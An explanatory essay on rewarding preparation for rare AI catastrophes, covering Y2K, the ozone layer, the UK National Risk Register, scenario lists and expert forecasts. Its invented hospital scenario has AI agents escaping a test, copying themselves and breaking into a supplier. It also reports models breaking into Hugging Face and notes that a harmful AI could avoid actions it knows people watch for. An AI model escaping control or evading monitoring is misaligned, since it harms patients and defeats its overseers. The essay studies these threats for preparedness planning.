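# Rewarding Preparation for Unlikely AI Catastrophes and Keeping the Risk Estimates Current

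## Why preparing for a rare AI catastrophe goes unrewarded

An AI catastrophe is an event that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible and that brings very large loss of life or damage. Researchers worry about events such as a pandemic that somebody starts with an AI system's help, a cyberattack that takes down power grids for weeks, and an AI system acting outside the control of the people who run it. Writers share no threshold for "very large", and some count deaths while others count dollars, so a probability of AI catastrophe means little until its author states the threshold.

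Preparedness is work people do before an event to make it less likely (prevention), spot it sooner, limit the harm or speed recovery. Governments, companies and charitable funders all pay for some of this work, but in most years no catastrophe occurs, whether the work was good or bad.

Most forms of preparedness are older than AI. A drill rehearses the response to an emergency. The US Navy ran one in 1999 for the year-2000 computer problem (Y2K), the fear that computers storing years as two digits would take 2000 for 1900. An AI company might rehearse discovering that someone has stolen one of its models. A monitoring system watches for early signs of trouble. For Y2K, the US government set up a centre where roughly 175 to 200 people rated each sector of the economy green, yellow or red, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.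 A similar centre could collect reports of AI systems breaking into computers. A stockpile holds supplies that nobody can make quickly enough in an emergency. The US reserve of protective equipment proved severely inadequate for Covid-19, according to Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025). Masks from such a reserve would also help against a disease designed with AI. A shutdown procedure puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2004) gives the example of railway crossing gates that drop when the power fails. The AI equivalent is a tested way to halt every running copy of a model and cut off its network access.

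People usually measure the value of preparation by how much it reduces expected loss, which is the probability of an event in a given period multiplied by the loss if it happens. If a hypothetical event has a 1% chance each year and would cost $200 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and work that halves the probability is worth $1 billion a year. If that work costs $50 million a year, it is worth 20 times what it costs. Yet the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is more than 90% whether or not the work is effective, so the buyer will probably spend $500 million over ten years and be unable to tell from the outcome whether it helped.

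### The arithmetic of quiet years

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p every year. The chance of n years in a row without one is then (1 − p)^n. Ten such years have a 90.4% chance if the yearly risk is 1%, and a 95.1% chance if preparation halves that risk to 0.5%. The ratio of the second chance to the first, 1.05 to 1, is the strength of the evidence that the preparation worked. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the preparation worked should be at about 51% after ten years without a catastrophe.

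| Quiet years in a row | Chance if preparation did nothing (1% a year) | Chance if it halved the risk (0.5% a year) | Odds in favour of "it worked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 1.29 to 1 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 1.66 to 1 |
| 595 | 0.25% | 5.1% | 20 to 1 |

It would take about 595 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a team had halved the risk. Even a team that had halved it would have only a 5% chance of going that long without a catastrophe, so it could almost never show that it had succeeded. If preparation had removed the risk altogether, reaching the same odds would still take 299 years.

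Judging teams by their failures works only a little better. Suppose that, among a large number of teams, half cut the annual risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% and the other half don't reduce it at all. Over ten years, 4.9% of the effective teams and 9.6% of the ineffective ones will have at least one catastrophe. If a funder dismissed every team that had one, about a third of the dismissed teams would be effective ones, and the funder would still be paying about 90% of the ineffective teams.

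Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of an operation that has not yet gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them that after n cases without a disaster, the highest risk still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level, is 3 divided by n. This rule holds for n above 30. Ten years without a disaster are too few for it, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 26% a year. The record is even less informative for AI, because the systems change every year and a quiet year with old systems is weak evidence about new ones.

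Anyone who wants to reward good preparation therefore has to look at things that can be observed more often than catastrophes, such as the faults a test uncovers or the minutes a team needs to complete a shutdown.

### The preparedness paradox and the prophet's paradox

Quiet years also change what people believe about the danger. When preparation keeps the harm small, many observers take this as a sign that the danger was small all along, an effect called the preparedness paradox.

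In *The Prophet's Paradox*, a Marginal Revolution blog post taken from his paper on pandemic preparation, the economist Alex Tabarrok describes a closely related problem for people who warn of disasters. He writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." He points out that people blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg but would hardly have thanked him for missing it. Tabarrok thinks this pushes governments to focus on coping with disasters rather than avoiding them. He cites the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, which found that planners had concentrated on the impact of a disease and neglected ways to stop its spread. The finding fits his account, though the planners may also have believed that nobody could stop a fast-moving virus.

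Both paradoxes assume that the preparation worked. That assumption needs checking in each case, because someone who raised a false alarm can also claim that preparation prevented the disaster.

### Y2K

Programmers in the 1960s left the century out of dates because storage was expensive, and few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. By the late 1990s, people feared that many systems would fail at once. American government and business spent about $100 billion on repairs. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, warns that the evidence for them is thin. 1 January 2000 passed with hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption. In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers that Quiggin cites, 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

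The best evidence that the repairs mattered comes from tests engineers ran beforehand. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would let nobody in or out. The British defence ministry discovered a fault that would have disabled its Rapier anti-aircraft missile. Other faults were missed and did harm. In January 2000 a laboratory system used at nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results; some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. Thomas, who collected these cases, had led Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and so had a stake in the answer, but the equipment's owners found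 most of the faults.

The problem was real, but it is much less clear that it justified spending $100 billion. The Senate Special Committee judged that it did. Quiggin argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that the owners of all but a few critical systems should have waited and repaired whatever broke. Critical systems, he says, typically go into their safest state when they fail, as the Swedish reactor did. Small firms made few preparations and reported few problems. He also cites a consultancy's forecast that 35% of failures would come during 1999. Since nobody reported a critical failure that year, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is a fair best guess but a poor upper limit, because a count of zero is compatible, at the surgeons' 95% level, with an average of up to three. On the consultancy's proportions, three in 1999 would mean five or six in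 2000.

Italy is the hardest case for defenders of Y2K spending. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group warned travellers to stay away, yet little went wrong. Thomas replies that late starters benefited from the work of early ones, because suppliers had already corrected their products and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. He also quotes market research estimating that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Quiggin responds that if a country could rely on other people's repairs, Australia should have tried it too.

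The committee found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". Poor reporting may explain part of it. Companies and governments had no incentive to publicise their faults, and 32 countries listed none on the official international website even though reliable news services had reported many. Another reason is that the forecasts had been wrong. In early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but by the last quarter of that year the figure was 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

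Y2K repairs to critical systems probably prevented real failures, while much of the remaining money probably achieved little. Nobody can say how much, because hardly anyone checked. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?*, the Senate committee avoided looking deeply into the value of the spending, and no other public, private or academic body studied the question. Australia's official account of its effort, which cost about A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits.

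Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives, which anyone designing rewards should consider. A manager who argued for waiting stood to gain little if he was right, and faced blame or a lawsuit if a system failed. A manager who ordered every possible repair was safe either way, because he could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Because people can't see the failures that preparation prevents, good preparation goes unthanked and waste is hard to detect.

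### The ozone layer

The evidence is firmer for ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs, and 197 countries eventually ratified it. The skin cancers that scientists warned of in the 1980s did not occur on the scale they feared, and a critic of Tabarrok's paper cited those warnings to him as an example of exaggeration.

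Measurements and simulations both provide evidence against the critic. CFC levels in the atmosphere are falling and the ozone layer has begun to recover, according to a climate scientist's 2021 article for the World Economic Forum, *Scientists have confirmed that the ozone layer is healing*. A team led by NASA scientist Paul Newman modelled the chemistry, winds and sunlight of a world that had kept emitting CFCs. In that world, global ozone falls below 110 Dobson units by 2065, according to NASA's *A World Without The Montreal Protocol*. Dobson units are the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead, and a healthy reading over Antarctica is around 275. The University of Exeter's *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming, research shows* summarises later modelling in which unchecked use of these chemicals also adds 2.5°C of warming.

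These simulations compare the treaty with no regulation at all. Some countries would probably have restricted CFCs without a treaty, so the simulations may overstate what it achieved. Still, the evidence that the treaty worked is much stronger than the evidence that Y2K spending did, because scientists understood the chemistry and could measure falling CFC levels decades before anyone could have counted the cancers. People preparing for AI catastrophes have few intermediate measurements of that quality.

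### Four causes of too little preparation

Invisible success is one reason why people prepare too little. Three others would remain even if everyone could see which preparations had worked.

Much of the benefit of preparing for a catastrophe goes to people who did not fund the preparation. *Some Economics of Pandemic Vaccination* (Conversable Economist, 2023) explains that vaccine makers capture only a very small share of their vaccines' value. They therefore have less reason to produce vaccines than society has to want them. The countries that started late on Y2K benefited from repairs that others had financed. An AI developer that delays a product for six months to make it harder to misuse bears the whole cost of the delay, but most of the people it protects are not its customers.

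Another obstacle is that the costs of preparation come now and the benefits come later, perhaps after the person who approved the spending has left. In *Pandemic Trust Fund*, Tabarrok (2020) mentions hospitals that lost their funding before anyone used them, and observes that rare events attract attention only when they happen.

Real doubt about whether the threat exists can also be a good reason to spend less. The engineers who lowered the expected failure rate of embedded chips in 1999 were correcting a mistake. There is more doubt about AI, because no catastrophe on this scale has yet occurred and forecasters disagree widely about the probability. Quiggin notes that honest doubt has its own incentive problem, because a sceptic who turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, while the savings from justified scepticism go to everybody.

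A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Paying for test results helps when success is invisible, but it will not persuade a company to protect strangers at its own expense. That requires a subsidy or the threat of liability for the damage. Short time horizons require funding that later officials cannot easily withdraw, and doubt requires better estimates.

### Whose incentives matter, and the cycle of work

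Four groups decide how much preparation takes place. Researchers and non-profit organisations do much of the work with grant funding, and their main problem is that funders cannot see what a grant prevented. AI developers control the systems but would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Elected governments can tax and regulate, but voters may not reward them for spending on preparedness. In Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), Tabarrok lists short-sighted voters and fear of blame among the ordinary political incentives behind the poor response to Covid-19. Staff in all these organisations run the drills and report the faults, and what they do depends on whom their managers promote and blame.

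Before anyone can pay these groups sensibly, someone has to decide what they should prepare for. That means listing the possible catastrophes, estimating a probability and a loss for each, and ranking them by how much the expected loss would fall with more spending. Money then goes to the people who can prepare for the scenarios at the top. The estimates then need revising and the cycle starts again, either on a set date or when a test, a new AI system or a near miss (an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not) provides new evidence.

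Revising the estimate is the easiest step to skip. Quiggin complains that when the Y2K forecasts became milder, nobody reconsidered the plans based on them. People make the opposite mistake out of complacency when they cut an estimate from 1% a year to almost nothing because ten years have passed without a catastrophe. Even if the risk were 1% a year, about nine decades in ten would pass without one.

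## Writing the list of catastrophes to prepare for

A funder that lists "rogue AI" as a danger still has to decide what to pay for. The phrase could mean a chatbot that insults customers or software agents that shut down a country's hospitals, and forecasters who disagree about its probability may have different events in mind. Chin (2025) argues in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people mostly describe AI catastrophes vaguely and rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems could lead to one.

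### What an entry needs

Chin's remedy is a causal pathway model, which maps how a danger turns into harm. It begins with a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it, and the consequence. In Chin's example of weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model's capability to help someone make them. The event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because the same knowledge of biology can also help medical researchers.

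These three parts explain a danger, but people need more information to estimate the risk and pay others to prepare for it. Estimators need a time period, because a 2% chance over one year is a much greater danger than a 2% chance over fifty. They also need a range of losses, and a measurable threshold so that everyone can agree afterwards whether the event happened. Someone has to be responsible for the entry. It should also list preparations that would change the outcome, because the payments are for those preparations.

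The table below turns "rogue AI" into a usable entry. The scenario and all its figures are invented.

| Part | Entry: escaped AI agents disable hospitals |
|---|---|
| Cause | During a security test, an AI developer's agents get out of the test environment through an unsecured network connection. |
| Chain of events | The agents copy themselves to outside servers and break into a software supplier that many hospitals use. The developer fails to halt every copy within 72 hours, and hospital systems fail in several countries. |
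| Threshold | At least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within a year of the escape, as counted by a panel appointed in advance |
| Period | The escape happens between 1 January and 31 December 2027. |
| Loss range | $10 billion to $300 billion, with a central estimate of $40 billion |
| Owner | A named official in the government's science department |
| Preparations | Blocking outside connections during tests, monthly shutdown drills, and paper procedures in hospitals |

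Each preparation interrupts the chain of events at a different point. Blocked connections prevent the escape, drills shorten the time until the last copy stops, and paper procedures let hospitals treat patients while their computers are down. A funder can check all three in a year without a catastrophe.

The early steps are realistic. OpenAI has admitted that several of its models together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. A break-in of that kind is far below the threshold in the table, and estimators would have to judge how often one would lead to an event that meets it.

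In *Dark Speculation*, a Harvard paper on estimating AI risks, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) also want scenarios to contain at least one point where a different decision would avert the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist asks an AI model for a cheap nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. They then add a rule that such a request to any AI model triggers checks on laboratories and possibly a warning to passengers. The rule gives the government something specific to build and test.

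Some catastrophes don't follow a chain of events that anyone could write down in advance. Chin notes that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures can combine in ways nobody expected. For such catastrophes, a clear threshold and preparations that limit the damage from any cause are more useful than a detailed chain.

### How the UK writes its list

The British government publishes a list of national dangers called the National Risk Register. It is the public version of a classified assessment, and officials follow the steps in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

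A department or another public body owns each risk. With the help of experts, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk after setting aside highly unlikely variations. The owner then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or in the next two years for attacks, because attack threats change faster. For attacks, the owner combines judgements of the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The percentage becomes a score from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%).

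Officials next score the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions (human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations) and combine these into one impact score. Experts from industry, charities, universities and government challenge the result by adding information, identifying uncertainty and helping to resolve inconsistent scores. Officials then plot likelihood against impact on a grid, with lines to show how uncertain each score is. The assessment finished in 2022 used 25,000 pieces of data and input from hundreds of experts, according to the Cabinet Office.

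The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes a scenario in which a pandemic from an unknown disease makes up to half the population ill. Officials give it the highest impact score and a 5–25% likelihood.

Such scores suit emergency planners better than someone dividing a budget among rare catastrophes. An attack and an accident can have the same likelihood score but different yearly risks, since a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year and a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5%. The lowest band covers everything below 0.2%, so a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-a-million event get the same score. A disaster ten times worse than one that scores 5 for impact also scores 5. Anyone listing AI catastrophes should therefore keep the original percentages and losses next to any scores.

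### Where AI appears in the UK register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, lists 95 risks. According to the official guide, the government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change is another. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method.

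The register also covers AI as something that can make sudden emergencies more likely or more serious. Whenever officials update the register, each risk's owner must give evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect that risk. The guide's example is cyberattacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled attackers.

The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register has seven new risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these attacks to rapid advances in AI. In the water scenario, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive software, and recovery takes several months. Officials put its likelihood at 5–25% and its death toll at up to 200, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government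 Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Estimators can work with a scenario like this, but a single likelihood score doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control, but he did not promise to include those scenarios in the national register.

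A separate AI register lets specialists write the scenarios, but it makes loss of control harder to compare with pandemics and power cuts. Chin's distinction between sudden and gradual loss of control suggests handling the two differently. A sudden loss of control happens at a particular time, so officials could estimate its likelihood and harm as they do for other emergencies. A gradual one, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, has no clear beginning and better fits the method used for chronic risks.

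The UK Cabinet Office chooses scenarios that represent the range of dangers and plans for the consequences they share, whatever the cause. This works well for response, because a hospital needs a generator in a blackout whether a storm or an AI system caused it, but less well for prevention. Someone deciding whether to pay for better control of AI agents needs to know how many blackouts AI would cause. A list of AI catastrophes should therefore record cause and consequence separately, so that hospital planners can sort it by consequence and funders of AI safety can sort it by cause.

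The government has since gone a little further. On 12 October 2026 it announced that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the plans set no timetable and placed no obligations on AI developers.

### Finding catastrophes nobody has listed

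Experts who review known dangers can still miss a catastrophe nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues blame this partly on what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An AI-assisted pandemic belongs in the second class, and by definition nobody can give an example from the third. Their proposed method, dark speculation, is meant to help people imagine events in the third class before they happen.

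In each round, an agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates the catastrophe's probability and the loss it would cause. The agency uses their answers to update its estimate of the total risk, publishes the story and the new figures, and begins another story.

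The paper adds up the losses using a compound Poisson process, a common insurance model. Catastrophes arrive at random but at a steady average rate, λ, and each causes a loss of random size, with an average of ξ. The expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-200 chance of happening each year and always costs $50 billion (both figures are invented). The expected loss is then $250 million a year. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the yearly loss varies, is about $3.5 billion, or 14 times the expected loss, because nearly every year has no loss and a very rare year has a loss 200 times the average.

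Carpenter and colleagues call their total the process-knowable risk estimate. It is the sum of λ × ξ over all observed and imagined catastrophes, and it leaves out unimagined ones. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who writes no scenarios. She knows about every catastrophe that has happened but notices each imagined one only with probability π, so on average she underestimates its expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 20% in the invented example, she counts an average of $50 million a year and misses $200 million.

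Her shortfall grows with each scenario she overlooks. If she gradually gets better at noticing dangers, writing scenarios helps less over time, so the early rounds are worth the most. Under the paper's stopping rule, she writes another scenario only if its expected benefit at least equals the cost of writing and assessing it.

These results come from a mathematical model. Carpenter and colleagues have not run a trial to see whether scenario writers and underwriters estimate risks better than other analysts. Much of the advantage follows from their assumptions that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero and that the analyst without scenarios can't estimate an imagined catastrophe better than the underwriters can. If the underwriters mistakenly thought that the one-in-200 catastrophe had a one-in-50 chance, they would put the expected loss at $1 billion a year, $750 million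 too high. An analyst who had never heard of the catastrophe would be only $250 million too low.

The assumption of a steady arrival rate is also doubtful for AI. The paper acknowledges that several attacks may follow quickly once somebody discovers a new weakness, and that a failure in the power grid can spread to transport and finance. Scenario writers may also keep producing dramatic or familiar stories. The paper recommends varied teams and audits of how they choose their subjects. Both should help, but neither can show how many catastrophes nobody has thought of.

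### A precedent in terrorism insurance

American insurers already estimate their losses from disasters that have never happened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, they must answer a government "data call", a request for figures that can include losses from an invented attack. In the scenario that Carpenter and colleagues quote, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023. The government specifies the coordinates, the size of the bomb, the amount of caesium and the wind, which carries the contamination about 10 kilometres north-east. Each insurer must estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and claims for injured workers.

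The detail makes the exercise possible. An insurer can check which buildings and employers it covers inside the contaminated area, and the government can add up the insurers' answers because they have all costed the same event.

However, insurers are asked to estimate only the losses in the scenario, not the probability of the attack. The scenario is therefore a precedent for half of dark speculation, arguably the easier half. The bomb also damages one city, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect many countries at once. Some of the costs of an AI catastrophe would fall on people and governments with no insurance, so insurers' figures alone would understate the total.

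### Choices in designing the list

A list can have a few broad entries or many narrow ones. The UK register has become more detailed. It grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 89 in 2023, according to Rowe's *UK risk register digest*, and had 95 in 2026. Narrow entries are easier to cost, but each has a tiny probability. The chance of a radiological bomb at a particular corner at a particular hour is practically zero, and a hundred such scenarios would cover little of the danger from radiological attacks. A broad entry such as "radiological attack on an American city" has a meaningful probability, but its cost depends on the city and the bomb.

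The best compromise is to assign the probability to the broad entry and use several narrow scenarios to estimate its losses. The Cabinet Office does something similar when it adds a second or third scenario for a risk whose effects or planning needs vary widely. For example, river, coastal and surface-water floods each have their own scenario.

The risk estimates can be added up only if the entries don't overlap. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid could appear under cyberattacks, power failures and loss of control, and the total would then count it three times. Assigning each event only to the earliest cause in its chain avoids this.

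The people writing the list also have to decide how much of it to publish. Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes and lets other organisations prepare without paying to develop the same scenarios, but it may also help attackers. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful goals could learn which actions people are watching for and choose others. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, though they recognise that secrecy makes it harder to share and combine information.

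The UK publishes most risks individually and groups the most sensitive ones by theme. The grid shows only each group's average score, so a group with one severe risk and several mild ones can look mild. For an AI list, it would be better to publish each entry's threshold, period, owner and estimates, and withhold only the technical steps that would help an attacker. Estimators with security clearance could still see those steps. Outsiders would need the thresholds and estimates to judge whether the owner had prepared for the right things.

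The list can describe either the worst plausible case or the full range of outcomes. A reasonable worst case gives planners a definite target, such as the number of hospital beds they would need. But it can badly understate the expected loss because it leaves out the extremes. As an invented example, suppose an AI-assisted epidemic has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 0.01% chance of killing 10 million. The first outcome contributes 100 expected deaths and the second 1,000. A list that dropped the second as highly unlikely would omit about 90% of the expected deaths.

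For this reason, each entry needs a range of losses, even if planners work from a single scenario. The range should include milder outcomes, since these happen more often and cheaper preparations may help with them.

### Whether vivid scenarios inflate belief

One objection to writing detailed stories is that they may make unlikely catastrophes feel likely. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but it can also make the story more convincing. If a chain has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. Someone who has read a gripping account of it may well guess higher.

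Carpenter and colleagues take the objection seriously. They consider a "red line event", a catastrophe with an expected loss so high that a regulator would ban or delay AI. If anxious underwriters believe a frightening story and overestimate its probability, they can push the total over that line, especially in the early rounds when there are few other estimates to dilute theirs, and an analyst who ignored the story would then do better.

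The paper recommends that the scenario writers and the underwriters be independent, because somebody who has spent weeks making a catastrophe plausible will find it hard to conclude that it almost certainly won't happen. An underwriter who had no part in the writing can read the story sceptically and give it a probability close to zero. The paper also warns regulators not to impose the strictest rules just because somebody has imagined the end of the world. It asks scenario writers to include people's likely response, because a story in which nobody tries to stop the disaster will exaggerate the losses.

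Independence reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it, because the underwriters read the same vivid story. Carpenter and colleagues' model assumes that sceptical underwriters make smaller mistakes about probability as the imagined catastrophe gets larger, but they offer no experiment to support this. The opposite seems at least as likely for AI, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest events.

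A funder could test for inflation cheaply by asking two groups of estimators for the probability of the same broad event. One group would see only the broad entry, with its threshold and period, and the other would also read the full story. A higher estimate from the second group would suggest inflation, although the story might also have alerted that group to a danger the first had overlooked. Asking the first group which causes it had considered would help distinguish these explanations.

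## Putting a probability on each catastrophe

Once an entry on the list has a threshold and a period, estimators can try to give it a probability. They can count similar past events, break the event into steps, adapt the methods engineers use for nuclear plants, ask a panel of experts, or run a forecasting tournament. For an event with no precedent, all of these methods rely on somebody's judgement, though they differ in how much of that judgement an outsider can check.

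### Counting past events

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. A car insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the insurer's estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on the data it picks, which is good enough for setting premiums.

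Base rates can sometimes help with events nobody has seen. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as asteroids get bigger, and extend that trend to very large ones. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

Nobody has a curve like that for AI, where the danger depends on what developers and governments do as well as on physics. Narayanan and Kapoor list the reference classes people have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, and argue that none of them helps estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. Base rates are more useful for smaller AI disasters and for single steps within a large one.

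### Breaking the event into steps

Estimators can also multiply the probabilities along the chain of events in an entry. Here is that calculation for the invented entry about escaped AI agents and hospitals, using invented percentages.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| Agents escape from a security test during 2027 | 20% |
| They copy themselves to outside servers and break into the hospitals' software supplier | 5% |
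| The developer fails to halt every copy within 72 hours | 50% |
| Hospital systems fail badly enough to meet the threshold | 20% |
| **Whole chain** | **0.1%** |

The main advantage is that we can find evidence for some steps even though the whole chain has never happened. AI agents have already broken out of tests, and monthly shutdown drills would show how often the developer misses the 72-hour limit. Evidence for the second and fourth steps would be much harder to find.

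Errors multiply along with the probabilities, so if the true figure for each step could be half or double the one in the table, the answer could be anywhere from 0.006% to 1.6%. The steps also affect each other. A developer that failed to notice the escape will probably be slow to halt the copies, so an average from routine drills would be too optimistic. The chain also covers only one route. Agents might get into hospitals through another supplier, and an estimator who omits that route will put the total too low.

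### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers use a more thorough version of the same idea, called probabilistic risk assessment. For a nuclear plant, they work out which sequences of failures could damage the reactor core, then combine the failure rates of the parts involved to estimate how likely each sequence is. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme. Aircraft makers use similar analysis to meet safety requirements, which can limit the chance of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

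Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the method doesn't transfer directly. Engineers can't readily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Retraining changes its behaviour, and a capable system may fail in ways the diagram omits. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

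Their version changes three things. Assessors search for hazards by working through the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, so they don't consider only the well-known dangers. They then trace how each feature could lead to harm in society. Finally, they split complicated scenarios into smaller parts, compare them with reference examples, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. They place the estimates in broad bands, such as one for each factor of ten, because the data can't support anything finer. The range for the hospital chain would overlap four bands of that width.

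The method needs assessors who know the system well and have time to examine it, and it can't make up for missing evidence. As Wisakanto and colleagues point out, testers who fail to get a model to show a dangerous ability haven't shown that the model lacks it. The extra work gives a funder a written record, so a reviewer who thinks the second step should be 1% instead of 5% can say so and see how much the total changes.

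### Surveys and expert panels

The easiest way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to survey many researchers by email. AI Impacts, a research project, has done this since 2016, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its latest survey. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was about 18%. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. They answered in December 2024, but the results weren't published until September 2026.

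The answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. It's hard to see how both answers could be right, and a respondent has no particular reason to notice the conflict.

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and then revise their answers, which gives them more reason to think their answers through. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion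 in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

Those figures are surprisingly high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. But the categories overlap, so the combined chance is probably lower.

### The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more useful for someone writing a list, because it asks about events with clear thresholds and surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it as a three-year project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions) and members of the public. Participants also explain their forecasts in writing.

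The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of its ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The forecasters mostly expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

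The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Forecasters considered one scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The middle column below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), shows the experts' estimates without a specified scenario.

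| AI catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | No scenario specified | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

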